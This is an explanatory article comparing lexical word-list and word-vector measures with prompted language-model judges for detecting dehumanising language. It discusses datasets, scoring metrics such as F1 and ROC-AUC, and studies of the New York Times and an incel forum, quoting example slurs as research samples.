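# Language models as judges of dehumanising content compared with lexical measures

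## What dehumanising language is and how detectors are tested

Dehumanising language describes people as less than fully human. The best-known cases compare a group to vermin, as radio broadcasters in Rwanda did when they called Tutsi people cockroaches. Psychologists also use the term for subtler descriptions, such as writing about patients or foreign workers as if they had no feelings or were interchangeable. Social scientists and online platforms use software to look for such language because there is too much text for people to read.

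Most detectors of dehumanising language are either lexical measures or model judges. A lexical measure computes a score from words. It may look up each word in a list that people have already rated, say for how pleasant the word is. Or it may represent words as vectors (lists of numbers learned from which words appear near each other) and calculate how close a text is to seed words such as "rat" and "cockroach". A model judge is a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, prompted with a text and a rubric with a definition, a set of allowed answers and perhaps some examples. It returns a label or a rating without being trained for that task. Studies often compare these detectors with a fine-tuned classifier, which is a model that researchers have trained further on examples labelled by humans.

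Which of these measures dehumanisation better depends a good deal on what one counts as dehumanisation, and on how one keeps score.

### Less than human, as opposed to disliked

Psychologists usually define dehumanisation as perceiving or treating people as if they were less than fully human. Baes, Raszewski and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse*, a study of forums where men blame women for their lack of romantic success. They add that dehumanisation usually comes with a negative view of the group but is distinct from hatred or dislike.

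An insult demeans people. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a writer who complains that members of a group "sound so silly" when they talk. A threat announces or urges harm, as in the paper's example of a call to kill off a whole group. Its example of dehumanising language comes from a robbery victim who calls the thief a "rat" of a certain group. *Beyond the Explicit* (Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates hatred with a post whose author swears at women and says he hates them. Under its guidelines, annotators should mark the post as offensive but not as dehumanising, because the author never says that women lack some human quality.

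Hatred and dehumanisation can each occur without the other. An army may hate an enemy general while fully recognising his intelligence and courage. A surgeon who refers to a patient as "the gallbladder in bed four" probably doesn't dislike the patient. A single post can also insult, threaten and dehumanise at once, so a labelling scheme that allows only one label per post can't record all three.

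### Two forms, each explicit or implicit

Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006), the most influential account of how people deny humanity to others, distinguishes two senses of being human. The first covers traits that separate humans from animals, such as reason, civility and morality. Denying people these traits makes them seem like animals, which Haslam calls animalistic dehumanisation. The second, which he calls human nature, covers traits that separate humans from machines, such as warmth, feeling and individuality. Denying people these traits makes them seem like objects or automata, which he calls mechanistic dehumanisation. People can deny others one set of traits while still granting them the other, as in the stereotypes of the heartless but rational bureaucrat and the irrational but passionate mob. Haslam also argues that neither form requires conflict or extreme dislike.

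This literature often discusses infrahumanisation, the tendency to credit outgroups (groups one does not belong to) with fewer complex emotions than one's own group. *Rethinking Models of Subtle Dehumanization in Social Psychology* (Brennan, 2024) gives optimism and nostalgia as examples of such emotions. Infrahumanisation is hard to detect in a single post, because a journalist who mentions a refugee's fear but not her nostalgia has not denied that she feels nostalgia. The tendency becomes visible only when one compares many texts about different groups, so even a good judge will mostly miss it if it scores posts one at a time.

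Mind denial means treating people as if they lacked thoughts or feelings. Baes and colleagues illustrate it with three short sentences from a forum post, which liken women to robots, accuse them of using others for gain, and say they have "zero empathy or compassion". They code the robot comparison as a denial of agency, the accusation as moral disgust and only the last remark as mind denial. Mind denial fits under both of Haslam's headings, since one can deny that a group has complex thoughts or that it has feelings.

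The remaining distinction is how openly a text dehumanises people. Explicit dehumanisation compares them to something non-human, while implicit dehumanisation denies them human traits without calling them non-human. Some studies use the terms "blatant" and "subtle" instead. Assenmacher and colleagues combine this distinction with Haslam's two forms to get four categories. The examples below come from their annotation guidelines.

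| | Animalistic | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Members of an ethnic group are "filthy little pigs" | "She is my possession. I can use her as I like." |
| Implicit | "Some women these days have no morals whatsoever." | "Swap them out with a dozen others, and no one would notice." |

For the explicit row, annotators should ignore compliments ("strong like a lion"), statements about actual animals, and posts that repeat a comparison to reject it, as when a migrant objects to the word "cockroaches". Comparisons to diseases, monsters or "savages" count as animalistic, and comparisons to tools or possessions count as mechanistic.

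The borders between the cells are not very firm. The guidelines' examples of implicit mechanistic dehumanisation include the statement that getting compassion from Republicans "is like asking a thermostat for a hug", which looks a lot like a comparison with a machine. The border with insult is a more serious difficulty. The implicit animalistic cell includes any portrayal of people as rude, irrational, unintelligent, childish or immoral, so calling a group stupid counts as dehumanising it, as does a large part of ordinary abuse. One argument for this wide definition is that Haslam's theory names exactly these traits. But a category that includes "they have no manners" no longer isolates the extreme language that worries people who study genocide. Psychology will not settle the matter for engineers either, because researchers have conceived of lesser humanness in a range of ways, as Haslam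 and Loughnan (2014) found when they surveyed the field in *Dehumanization and infrahumanization*.

### Three labelled collections

Researchers test a detector on texts that people have already labelled. Most of the evidence on dehumanisation comes from three collections of such texts, and each uses its own definition of the term.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, built their dataset by having trained annotators, from a team of twenty, try to write entries that a hate-speech classifier would get wrong. The researchers then retrained the classifier on those entries and the annotators tried again, for four rounds and 41,255 entries in all. From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits that flipped the label of another entry, for instance by changing "black people" to "the local council". From the third round, annotators also took inspiration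 from real hateful posts, which they had to alter substantially. The dataset is a hard test, especially for methods that rely on single words, but its text is invented and does not show what people typically post.

Just over half of the entries are hateful. From the second round on, each hateful entry carries exactly one type:

- derogation (9,907 entries)
- animosity, meaning implicit or subtle abuse (3,439)
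- dehumanisation (906)
- threatening language (606)
- support for hateful entities (207)

The definition of dehumanisation is the broad psychological one, but the explanation beneath it mentions leeches, cockroaches, insects, germs and rats. An annotator who follows that explanation will look for comparisons to vermin, and could reasonably label a subtler denial of humanity as animosity. A judge that later calls the same entry dehumanising will be marked wrong.

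Saffari and colleagues made two test sets from this collection, each containing all 906 dehumanising entries. The easier set adds 906 entries drawn at random, of which 414 are hateful in some other way and 492 are not hateful. The harder set adds 906 entries that are all hateful: 652 of derogation, 209 of animosity, 36 threats and 9 expressions of support for hateful entities.

The second collection, Measuring Hate Speech, consists of real comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues gathered them between March and August 2019, oversampling comments that an earlier model had scored as likely to be hateful or supportive (*Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, 2020). *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports 50,070 comments and 11,143 American crowd-workers, or 39,565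 comments and 8,472 workers after careless or suspicious raters were removed. Workers answered ten questions about each comment they rated, on topics from sentiment to genocide. For the "dehumanize" item, they rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that the comment dehumanises the group in question. The only guidance was a hint in brackets, "by comparing them to an animal", so raters otherwise had to supply their own definition.

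This item produces ratings, so a yes-or-no label requires a cut-off. Assenmacher and colleagues use an average rating of at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, which gives 2,476 clear cases. The collection also ranks dehumanisation as more hateful than hostility but less hateful than violence and genocide. This ranking is in tension with Haslam's view that dehumanisation can occur without hostility.

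The design has one feature that the other two collections lack. It lets analysts separate what a comment contains from how readily a given rater sees hate in it. They fit a Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing, in which

log-odds of giving a rating rather than the one below it = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the item − severity of the rater − threshold for that rating.

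Severity means how much evidence a rater needs before giving a high rating, so a more severe rater flags less. If one rater is one unit more severe than another, her odds of moving up a step on the same comment and item are about 2.7 times lower. The same calculation works for language models. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the ten items verbatim to nine models and placed the models on the human scale.

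Assenmacher and colleagues built the newest of the three collections around the grid above. It holds 16,000 Twitter and Reddit posts from 2013 to 2023, half in English and half in German. To find candidates, the researchers turned items from psychological questionnaires into templates, such as one saying that a target group is "childish in their decision making", and searched for real posts with a similar meaning. They also searched for posts resembling known dehumanising examples and ones invented by a language model. Three crowd-workers marked the dehumanising words in each post, and the majority decided. For the test data, three of the researchers labelled posts themselves and discussed their disagreements, which gave 800 expert-labelled posts per dimension.

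Even the negative examples in this collection resemble dehumanisation, because a search retrieved every post for that resemblance. By majority vote, about 40% of the English candidates for explicit dehumanisation qualified, as did 59% of the candidates for implicit dehumanisation.

The sentence "they have no manners", said of an ethnic group, is dehumanising under the guidelines of Assenmacher and colleagues, which contain a nearly identical example. In the collection of Vidgen and colleagues, it would more likely count as derogation or animosity. In Measuring Hate Speech, whether it counts as dehumanising depends on who rates it. A judge with one fixed idea of dehumanisation therefore cannot do well on all three, and a low score on any of them may reflect a different definition as much as a failure of understanding.

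The collections also differ in which groups they count as targets. Vidgen and colleagues do not count attacks on men, white people or heterosexuals as hate. Kennedy and colleagues include dominant groups, and Assenmacher and colleagues include political parties, prisoners and medical patients.

### Keeping score

Suppose a judge sees 200 texts, of which human annotators have labelled 100 as dehumanising.

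| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the judge gets right: 170 out of 200, or 85%. Sensitivity (many papers say "recall") is the share of dehumanising texts that it flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves alone, here 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 out of 90, or 89%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in their harmonic mean,

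F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity),

which comes to 84%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a judge cannot make up for terrible precision with perfect sensitivity, at least not entirely.

ROC-AUC suits detectors that give a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, as lexical measures generally do. To calculate it, one moves the cut-off from strictest to loosest, plots sensitivity against the share of non-dehumanising texts wrongly flagged, and takes the area under the curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen dehumanising text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-dehumanising text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The judge in the table, which can only answer yes or no, has an ROC-AUC of 0.85.

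Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree beyond chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the judge and the human labels in the table treated as two raters, they disagree on 30 texts, or 15%. Pairing all 400 of their answers at random would produce disagreement 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Human annotators often agree with each other less than that when labelling dehumanisation. The crowd-workers of Assenmacher and colleagues, for example, reached 0.39 on explicit dehumanisation in English.

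Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common dehumanisation is in the test set, while sensitivity and specificity need not. Kennedy and colleagues put hate speech at 1% or less of online comments. Given 10,000 comments of which 100 are dehumanising, the same judge would again flag 80 of those, but it would also wrongly flag 990 of the remaining 9,900. Its precision would fall from 89% to about 7%. None of the three collections resembles that setting, so their precision figures are a poor guide to the precision a moderator would get.

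The same dependence makes F1 misleading on balanced test sets, which have equal numbers of dehumanising and other texts. A judge that labels every text dehumanising catches all the dehumanising ones, so its sensitivity is 100%. Half of its flags are right, so its precision is 50%. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%, although its accuracy is only 50%. A judge that tossed a coin would have an F1 of only about 50%. The always-yes judge does poorly on other measures. Its specificity is zero, its ROC-AUC is 0.5, and its alpha against the human labels is about −0.33, which is worse than chance.

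Both test sets of Saffari and colleagues are balanced, so labelling every text dehumanising gives an F1 of 66.7%. In one of their configurations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 68.0% on the harder set, barely above this baseline, with an accuracy of 53.9%. The baseline depends on the share of dehumanising texts in the test set. If that share is p, the baseline is 2p/(1 + p), which is about 46% when p is 30% and about 2% when p is 1%. An F1 of 60% is therefore below the baseline on a balanced set but well above it when p is 1%.

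## The case for lexical measures

Most researchers who use lexical measures want to know how a newspaper or forum describes a group of people, and whether that description has changed over the years, rather than whether a single post is dehumanising. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, designed the first large-scale method for this. They took four components of dehumanisation from the psychological literature: negative evaluation of a group, denial of its agency, moral disgust at it, and comparison of its members to vermin. They then looked for word choices that would indicate each component.

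### From words to scores

The simplest trace of negative evaluation is valence, which means how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. Mendelsohn and colleagues took their valence ratings from the NRC VAD lexicon, a list of about 20,000 English words that crowd-workers rated for valence, arousal and dominance. Ratings run from 0 to 1. "Love" and "happy" are near the top for valence and "nightmare" is near the bottom. The score of a paragraph is an ordinary average:

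valence = sum of the ratings of the paragraph's listed words / number of listed words.

An average like this cannot tell who did what to whom. "A violently attacked B" comes out as very negative, though the writer may well sympathise with B. To deal with this, the researchers added connotation frames, which are lists of what a verb implies about its subject and its object. Their list covers about 900 verbs. For "attack", it gives the writer's attitude as −0.6 toward the attacker and 0.23 toward the victim. A parser (a program that works out the grammar of a sentence) finds the cases in which the group is the subject or object of a listed verb, and then

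writer's attitude = sum of the scores for the group's role / number of such cases.

Many sentences mention a group without putting it in either position, so a third measure uses word vectors. The researchers trained vectors on each year of a newspaper, found the 500 words whose vectors were closest to the vector for a group label such as "gay", and averaged the valence of those words.

They measured agency with a second set of connotation frames, which covers nearly 2,000 verbs and marks whether each one presents its subject as active or passive. In "X searched for Y", X has high agency, and in "X waited for Y", X has low agency. The score is a simple fraction:

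agency = cases where the group is the subject of a high-agency verb / all cases where it is the subject of a listed verb.

The researchers' second measure of agency was the average dominance rating of the 500 nearest neighbours. Words such as "powerful" and "success" rate high in dominance, while "frail" and "penniless" rate low. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a proxy, because dominance concerns power over others and agency concerns control over oneself.

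For moral disgust and vermin they used seed words. The vermin list contains "vermin", "rodents", "rats", "mice", "cockroaches", "termites", "bedbugs" and "fleas", along with some singular forms. They left out "mouse" and "flea" in the singular because these words more often had other meanings in the newspaper. The disgust list has more than thirty words and word stems, such as "sin" and "pervert", and comes from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which psychologists compiled to study moral intuitions. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the vectors of the seed words and f₁, f₂ and so on are their frequencies, the vector for the whole concept is

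c = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The association between a group label with vector g and the concept is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(g, c) = g · c / (|g| |c|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A group can score high on this measure even if nobody ever calls its members cockroaches. It is enough that the label tends to appear among the same words as "cockroaches" does, for instance because writers say that members of the group "scurry" where others hurry.

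Suppose that in the sentence "Dirty migrants await rescue", the valence ratings are 0.15 for "dirty", 0.50 for "await" and 0.80 for "rescue". All numbers in this example are invented. It is best to leave out the group label, as Mendelsohn and colleagues did with theirs, because raters' prejudices about a group can affect how they rate its name. The sentence's valence is the average of the three ratings, 1.45 / 3, or 0.48. This is about neutral, because the high rating for "rescue" offsets the low one for "dirty". If "await" implies an attitude of 0.10 toward its subject, the writer appears mildly favourable to the migrants. "Await" is a low-agency verb, so the agency score is 0 out of 1.

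The vermin score needs vectors, and these come from the whole collection of texts rather than from the sentence. Suppose that they have two dimensions instead of the usual hundred or more, that "migrants" is (2, 1), "rats" is (1, 3) and "cockroaches" is (1, 7), and that "rats" is three times as common as "cockroaches". The vermin vector is then (1, 4), and the association is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (√5 × √17) = 0.65.

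If "Americans" is (4, 1), its association with vermin is 0.47. The figure of 0.65 means little by itself, but the comparison suggests that these texts associate migrants with vermin more closely than they do Americans.

These scores are a poor measure of the sentence as a whole and reflect almost none of the contempt in "dirty migrants". In *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, Mohammad (2020), who created the NRC lexicon, tells its users not to draw inferences about a single sentence from the ratings of its words. He also tells them to compare scores with one another, because the absolute values have no meaning.

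### Three decades of the New York Times

Mendelsohn and colleagues applied their method to the *New York Times* from January 1986 to December 2015. They collected 93,977 paragraphs that mention LGBTQ people, and compared "gay" with "homosexual" because the two words refer to the same people but seem to convey different attitudes. They also analysed "American" to check that any change was not simply happening across the whole newspaper. The table shows the thirty-year trend for each measure.

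| Measure | "Gay" | "Homosexual" |
|---|---|---|
| Valence of paragraphs | More positive | More positive |
| Writer's attitude, from verbs | More positive | More negative |
| Valence of nearest words | More positive | Slightly more negative |
| Agency, from verbs | Lower | Lower, falling twice as fast |
| Dominance of nearest words | Higher | No significant change |
| Association with moral disgust | Weaker | No significant change, but stronger after 2000 |
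| Association with vermin | Weaker | No significant change |

On most measures, the newspaper's descriptions of gay people became more humanising, but the associations of the word "homosexual" did not improve as much. In 2015 the words closest to "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality", while those closest to "homosexual" included "bestiality", "pedophilia" and "adultery".

The results for agency are the least convincing. The verbs suggest that gay people lost agency over the period, while the neighbouring words suggest that they gained power, so the two are probably not both good measures of the same thing. A check with human readers gives some reason to doubt the measure based on neighbouring words, which is called dominance. The researchers took the paragraphs that scored as most and least dehumanising on each of their four vector-based measures, 120 paragraphs per measure,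 and had three crowd-workers rate each one. The human ratings differed in the direction that the scores predicted for valence, disgust and vermin, but did not differ significantly for dominance (p = 0.19).

A second worry concerns the word "homosexual". By 2013 the newspaper had confined it to specific references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and to quotations and paraphrases, so it is unsurprising that it appeared in more negative contexts than "gay". It had also become rare, appearing in 208 paragraphs in 2014, compared with 3,669 for "gay". The finding that the word became more derogatory is probably right, but it is much weaker evidence that the newspaper's journalists came to think worse of anyone. The human ratings also suggest this, because the gap between the most and least dehumanising paragraphs was largest when workers judged the attitudes of people mentioned in the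 text, and smallest when they judged the author's.

### Ten million posts by incels

*A linguistic analysis of dehumanization toward substance use* later applied the framework to news about people who use drugs. Baes and colleagues applied it to 10.3 million posts from an incel forum to test whether the men who write there dehumanise women more than they dehumanise other men. They tracked 60 terms for women and 39 for men from 2018 to 2024. Both lists mix ordinary words and pronouns with the forum's own slang, such as "foid" and "stacy" for women and "chad" and "soyboy" for men.

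Baes and colleagues made several changes to the method. Their valence score covers only the five words on either side of a group term instead of a whole paragraph, which ties the score more closely to the group. They replaced the vermin list with a long list of common animal names, because insults on such forums use many animals besides rats and cockroaches. They also added a measure of mind denial, which the original framework lacked. It uses the Mind Perception Dictionary, a list of 326 terms for thoughts, feelings and perceptions that the psychologists Schweitzer and Waytz published in 2021. Baes and colleagues averaged the vectors of these terms and calculated how close each group term was to the average, counting low similarity as mind denial.

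Mendelsohn and colleagues used static vectors, which give each word one position regardless of the sentence, whereas Baes and colleagues used contextual vectors, which a language model computes for each occurrence of a word. Baes and colleagues further trained a separate copy of BERT, an early language model, on each year's posts, and checked the training by having a copy fill in a blanked-out word. They then averaged all the vectors for a word within a year. This again leaves a single vector per word per year, so some of the information from context is lost.

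Taking disgust, animality, mind denial and agency denial together, terms for women scored 0.10 higher than terms for men on a standardised scale (one-sided p = .033). This is a small difference on thin evidence. A one-sided test looks for a difference only in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about .07. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.21 and so includes zero. None of the four dimensions differed reliably on its own:

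| Dimension | Women minus men | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disgust | 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.62 |
| Animal likeness | 0.14 | −0.23 to 0.52 |
| Mind denial | −0.06 | −0.44 to 0.32 |
| Agency denial | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.27 |

These differences did not change significantly between 2018 and 2024. The researchers analysed negative evaluation separately and found that it worsened for both sexes. In the paper's text, women are evaluated slightly more negatively than men, but in its table women have slightly higher averages, which indicate more positive evaluation (0.57 against 0.56 for valence). The gap is tiny either way. The one clear difference was in a supplementary measure, in which words near the terms for men had higher dominance ratings.

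This result suggests that incels dehumanise women hardly more than men, which is less absurd than it sounds because incels often describe themselves and other men in degrading terms. Baes and colleagues cite a study of the same forum in which 52% of dehumanising metaphors were aimed at women, 27% at incels themselves and 21% at other men, a nearly even split between the sexes.

The other possibility is that the vectors barely separate women from men, and so would not reveal much difference in how the forum dehumanises them. In 2018, six of the ten words closest to the average vector for women were also among the ten closest to the average vector for men: "dislikes", "snooty", "planky", "sneering", "imagines" and "goalie", the last of which has no obvious connection to either sex. Baes and colleagues do not report checking their new mind and animal measures against human readers, which would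 have helped to decide between the two explanations.

### Why researchers still count words

Defenders of lexical measures give four main reasons for using them, despite results like these and even though a model judge can assess the post as a whole.

With lexical measures, researchers can trace a score back to words. In 1999 the words closest to "gay" in the *New York Times* had an unusually low valence. Mendelsohn and colleagues looked at which of these words were new that year, and found "homicidal", "imprisoned" and "hatred", as well as "wyoming". The newspaper had been covering the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming. The drop therefore reflected reports of a crime against a gay man rather than a newspaper turning against gay people, and anyone with the word list could find this out. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues on similar grounds that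 static vectors remain unusually good scientific instruments, since a researcher can inspect a word's neighbours directly.

Lexical measures lose some of their advantage in interpretability as they become more sophisticated. Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that word counts are easy to interpret but often inaccurate, while vectors are more accurate but harder to interpret. Contextual vectors are harder still. According to Plisiecki, they mix meaning with grammar, punctuation and word frequency, so the cosine between two of them may be a poor measure of similarity in meaning. The incel study gained flexibility by using contextual vectors but lost some interpretability.

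Defenders also value repeatability. A list of ratings and a formula will give the same score for the same text next year, on any computer, whereas a company may alter or withdraw the model used as a judge. The vector measures are repeatable only if researchers keep the trained vectors, because training involves chance. Mendelsohn and colleagues trained ten sets of vectors for each year and averaged the results.

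A stable answer can become wrong, though. Mohammad points out that words' associations shift over time while the entries in a lexicon stay largely fixed. *HALTT* (2026) follows 19 English terms that have a derogatory sense alongside a literal or older one, among them "swine", "snowflake" and "karen". A lexicon compiled before "snowflake" became an insult will miss its derogatory sense. Researchers can update the lexicon, but they must then rescore all the old texts to keep scores comparable from year to year.

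Lexical measures also keep the dimensions of dehumanisation separate. They can show that a group's association with disgust is falling while its agency is falling too, which a single label of "dehumanising" would hide. Baes and colleagues put a lot of weight on this. The separation is imperfect, however. *Ousiometrics* (2021) shows that valence, arousal and dominance are not independent in the NRC lexicon, so a group whose neighbours are unpleasant words may also appear weak partly for that reason. Nor does the argument favour lexical measures over model judges as such, since a researcher could ask a judge separate questions about disgust, animals, minds and agency, which Baes and colleagues themselves recommend trying.

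Researchers who use lexical measures do so mainly because they are studying a body of text over time. Baes and colleagues argue that labels on single posts are not designed to describe how the forms of dehumanisation combine and persist in a community. A word list can also measure a trend correctly even if it misclassifies many individual posts, as long as it does so about equally often in every period, because the errors then cancel out when the periods are compared.

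Work on emotion suggests that word lists can be accurate over many texts even when they are unreliable on single ones. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) reports that they usually do worse than random guessing on single sentences. But *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) describes experiments by Teodorescu and Mohammad in which word-list scores averaged over 100 or more texts tracked the true course of an emotion with an accuracy of 0.9 or higher. Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite the same experiments in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025). They concede that language models are more accurate on a single text but argue that word lists are good enough for comparing large groups of texts. Nobody has shown the same for dehumanisation, which is more complicated to detect than joy or anger.

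A researcher could also track change over time by running a model judge on every post and plotting the share it flags each year. This would probably work better than word vectors for open comparisons to animals, but it would work less well for diffuse associations. In all the *New York Times* paragraphs about LGBTQ people, Mendelsohn and colleagues found no writer who directly compared them to vermin, and only three paragraphs that mentioned the comparison explicitly, in order to criticise it. A judge that checked each paragraph for the metaphor would correctly have flagged almost nothing for thirty years, yet the word vectors show "gay" moving away from vermin over that period.

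A movement like that does not necessarily mean less dehumanisation. LGBTQ terms moved away from disgust rapidly in the late 1980s and early 1990s, for example, but the disgust list includes many words for disease, and Mendelsohn and colleagues think the change probably reflects declining attention to AIDS. A newspaper can report less on AIDS without changing its view of the people dying of it.

### Where the scores go wrong

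The statistical defence fails when errors tend to go in the same direction. "Marriage", "family" and "mother" have high valence ratings, so a paragraph about gay marriage tends to score as positive even if it argues against gay marriage. If a newspaper begins to cover gay marriage more, its valence scores for gay people will rise whichever side its writers take. This may explain some of the rise in paragraph valence that Mendelsohn and colleagues found. The verb-based measure depends less on the topic, and it rose too, which is reassuring.

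The errors of lexical measures are easy to see on single texts. Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, tested a baseline that combined keywords with the mean valence of a passage. They ran it on 918 passages from film subtitles and political forums that two people had labelled. The baseline had a sensitivity of 0.75 but a precision of 0.24, so about three in four of its flags were wrong. Its F1 was 0.36, compared with 0.59 for a fine-tuned classifier, which had a precision of 0.65 and a sensitivity of 0.55.

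The test overstates even the baseline's sensitivity, because Engelmann and colleagues gathered the passages by searching for the same keywords the baseline used, so a dehumanising passage without any of them could never enter the test. They also counted negative evaluation of a group as dehumanisation, which should favour a method based on valence. However, this baseline is much cruder than the framework of Mendelsohn and colleagues, who never proposed theirs as a filter for single posts. The test is good evidence against using word lists for moderation, but it provides little evidence about using them to study thirty years of a newspaper.

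Negation causes some of the worst mistakes. In 1986 the *New York Times* printed excerpts from a Supreme Court decision that the Constitution "does not protect private homosexual relations". The verb-based measure counted "protect" but did not account for "not", and scored the passage as strongly favourable (0.73). In 2003 the newspaper reported that only two of seven politicians at an event supported gay marriage unambiguously. Words such as "supported" and "marriage" gave that paragraph a valence of 0.78.

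Negation may do even more damage to the measure of mind denial. The measure treats a group's closeness to words for thoughts and feelings as a sign that writers credit the group with a mind. But the most direct denial, "women have no feelings", also puts "women" close to "feelings". Over millions of posts, a forum obsessed with women's supposed lack of empathy could score high for attributing minds to them. Contextual vectors may reduce this problem, since the model takes some account of the word "no", but the incel study does not test by how much.

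Quotations also cause problems for lexical measures. One of the three *New York Times* paragraphs about vermin quotes a woman who says that "the equating of gay men to vermin is appalling". She is defending gay men, but a measure based on which words appear together counts her sentence as evidence of the association she objects to. Mendelsohn and colleagues kept quotations on purpose, because a newspaper chooses whom to quote. That is reasonable for a study of what readers encounter, but a serious flaw for anyone who wants to know what the writer thinks. Human annotators tend to treat quotations differently. Engelmann and colleagues, for example, did not label a passage as dehumanising if it merely recounted how someone had dehumanised another person. Sarcasm causes errors for much the same reason. One columnist mocked a politician's claim that gay soldiers could "strengthen Al Qaeda", and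 the verb list scored "strengthen" as praise of the soldiers.

Animal words can also refer to actual animals. Engelmann and colleagues also trained word vectors on their passages and found that several ethnic labels lay closer to animal words than "american" did. One of their example sentences says that cruelty is cruelty, "whether the victim be a chicken" or a malnourished member of an ethnic group. The writer means a real chicken and is asking for compassion toward both victims. Static vectors also cannot distinguish "mouse" the animal from "mouse" the computer device.

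Finally, a lexicon can't score a word it doesn't contain. Engelmann and colleagues found a forum post that called Gavin Newsom, then governor of California, "Newslime". A reader who knows his name can see that the post compares him to slime, but no lexicon will have an entry for the word. A larger lexicon would cover more rare words, but not newly invented puns.

Baes and colleagues name coined slurs first among the things their indices are not designed to capture, and their treatment of "foid" shows why. The word is short for "femoid", a blend of "female" and "humanoid" or "android", so it insults women by implying that they are not quite human. The researchers included it in their list as a term for women, and their valence score rates the words around it but not the term itself. If every poster on the forum replaced "women" with "foids" and changed nothing else, the valence of the surrounding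 words and the agency of the verbs would stay the same.

They also mention narrative framing and threats. A story in which a woman leaves a devoted husband as soon as he loses his job may portray her as a creature without loyalty or feeling, without using any word that a list marks as disgusting or animal. A threat may contain low-valence words such as "kill", but so may a news report of a murder, and an average of ratings cannot distinguish the two. For these reasons, Baes and colleagues do not take their small difference as proof that the forum represents women and men equally, and they cite a large body of qualitative research that found sexualised insults and violent stories aimed disproportionately at women.

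## The case for prompted model judges

Most people easily understand the puns, quotations and stories that lexical measures get wrong. The case for model judges is that large language models can now understand them too, and can do so for millions of posts.

### From post to verdict

Suppose someone writes, "My uncle says refugees are rats. The real rats are the bankers." To judge this post, a program inserts it into a prompt. Saffari and colleagues wrote three prompts, each telling the model that it is an expert in psychology. The zero-shot prompt, which contains no examples, asks the model to identify the target groups and decide whether the author dehumanises each one. The few-shot prompt adds five examples of dehumanising posts and asks for one of three labels for each group: none, subtle or blatant. The "explainable" prompt is the few-shot prompt with an added request for a short explanation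 of each label.

The model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes how probable every next piece is, given the prompt and what it has written so far. Saffari and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses among these pieces, to zero, so it always picks the most probable one. In the example, a good judge would name two groups and label the refugees "none" and the bankers "blatant". The model writes each explanation after the label, so the explanation can't change that label, though it might affect the next group's label.

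Saffari and colleagues then combine the labels into one verdict, counting a post as dehumanising if any group in it gets a qualifying label. They tried two cut-offs, one that accepts only "blatant" and one that also accepts "subtle". The example counts as dehumanising under both because the label for the bankers is "blatant".

None of these prompts defines dehumanisation. The model has to rely on what it learned about the word in training and, in two of the prompts, on five examples, most of which compare people to animals or call them subhuman. A rubric can be much more explicit. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) contains an entry with one slot for the group and another for the non-human thing, which may be an animal, vermin, a disease or an object. Each option comes with an example and a counter-example, such as "Immigrants are just tools to be used" and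 "My phone is just a tool". These counter-examples are rather easy because they don't mention a group of people. A harder one would mention both immigrants and tools without equating them.

### Why a judge should do better

A judge's label depends on the order of the words and the grammar that connects them, while an average of word ratings would be the same if the words were shuffled. This matters for the data of Vidgen and colleagues, whose annotators wrote many entries in which the tone of the individual words doesn't match the meaning of the whole. Some non-hateful entries abuse actual animals, as in "dogs are just beasts, kick them if they annoy you", and others deny a stereotype, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Some hateful entries have cheerful wording, such as one whose writer would "just love it" if people of a certain colour left the office. A valence score would tend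 to misclassify all three kinds of entry.

A judge can also connect a description to the people it describes. Connotation frames do this too, but only when the group is the subject or object of a verb on the list. They don't help with "The real rats are the bankers", because the verb "are" doesn't indicate the writer's attitude. Baes and colleagues, who used lexical measures themselves, think language models are better than such measures at identifying dehumanising posts, probably because the models encode context and the relations between words.

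The same ability probably helps with negation and quotation, but Saffari and colleagues give no separate results for negated or quoted attacks, so their study does not show how large the advantage is. The wording of two of their prompts may even have reduced it. The zero-shot prompt asks whether the author dehumanises a group, but the other two ask whether the group is "subjected to any form of dehumanization". A model that took this wording literally could flag the refugees in the example, since the uncle does dehumanise them.

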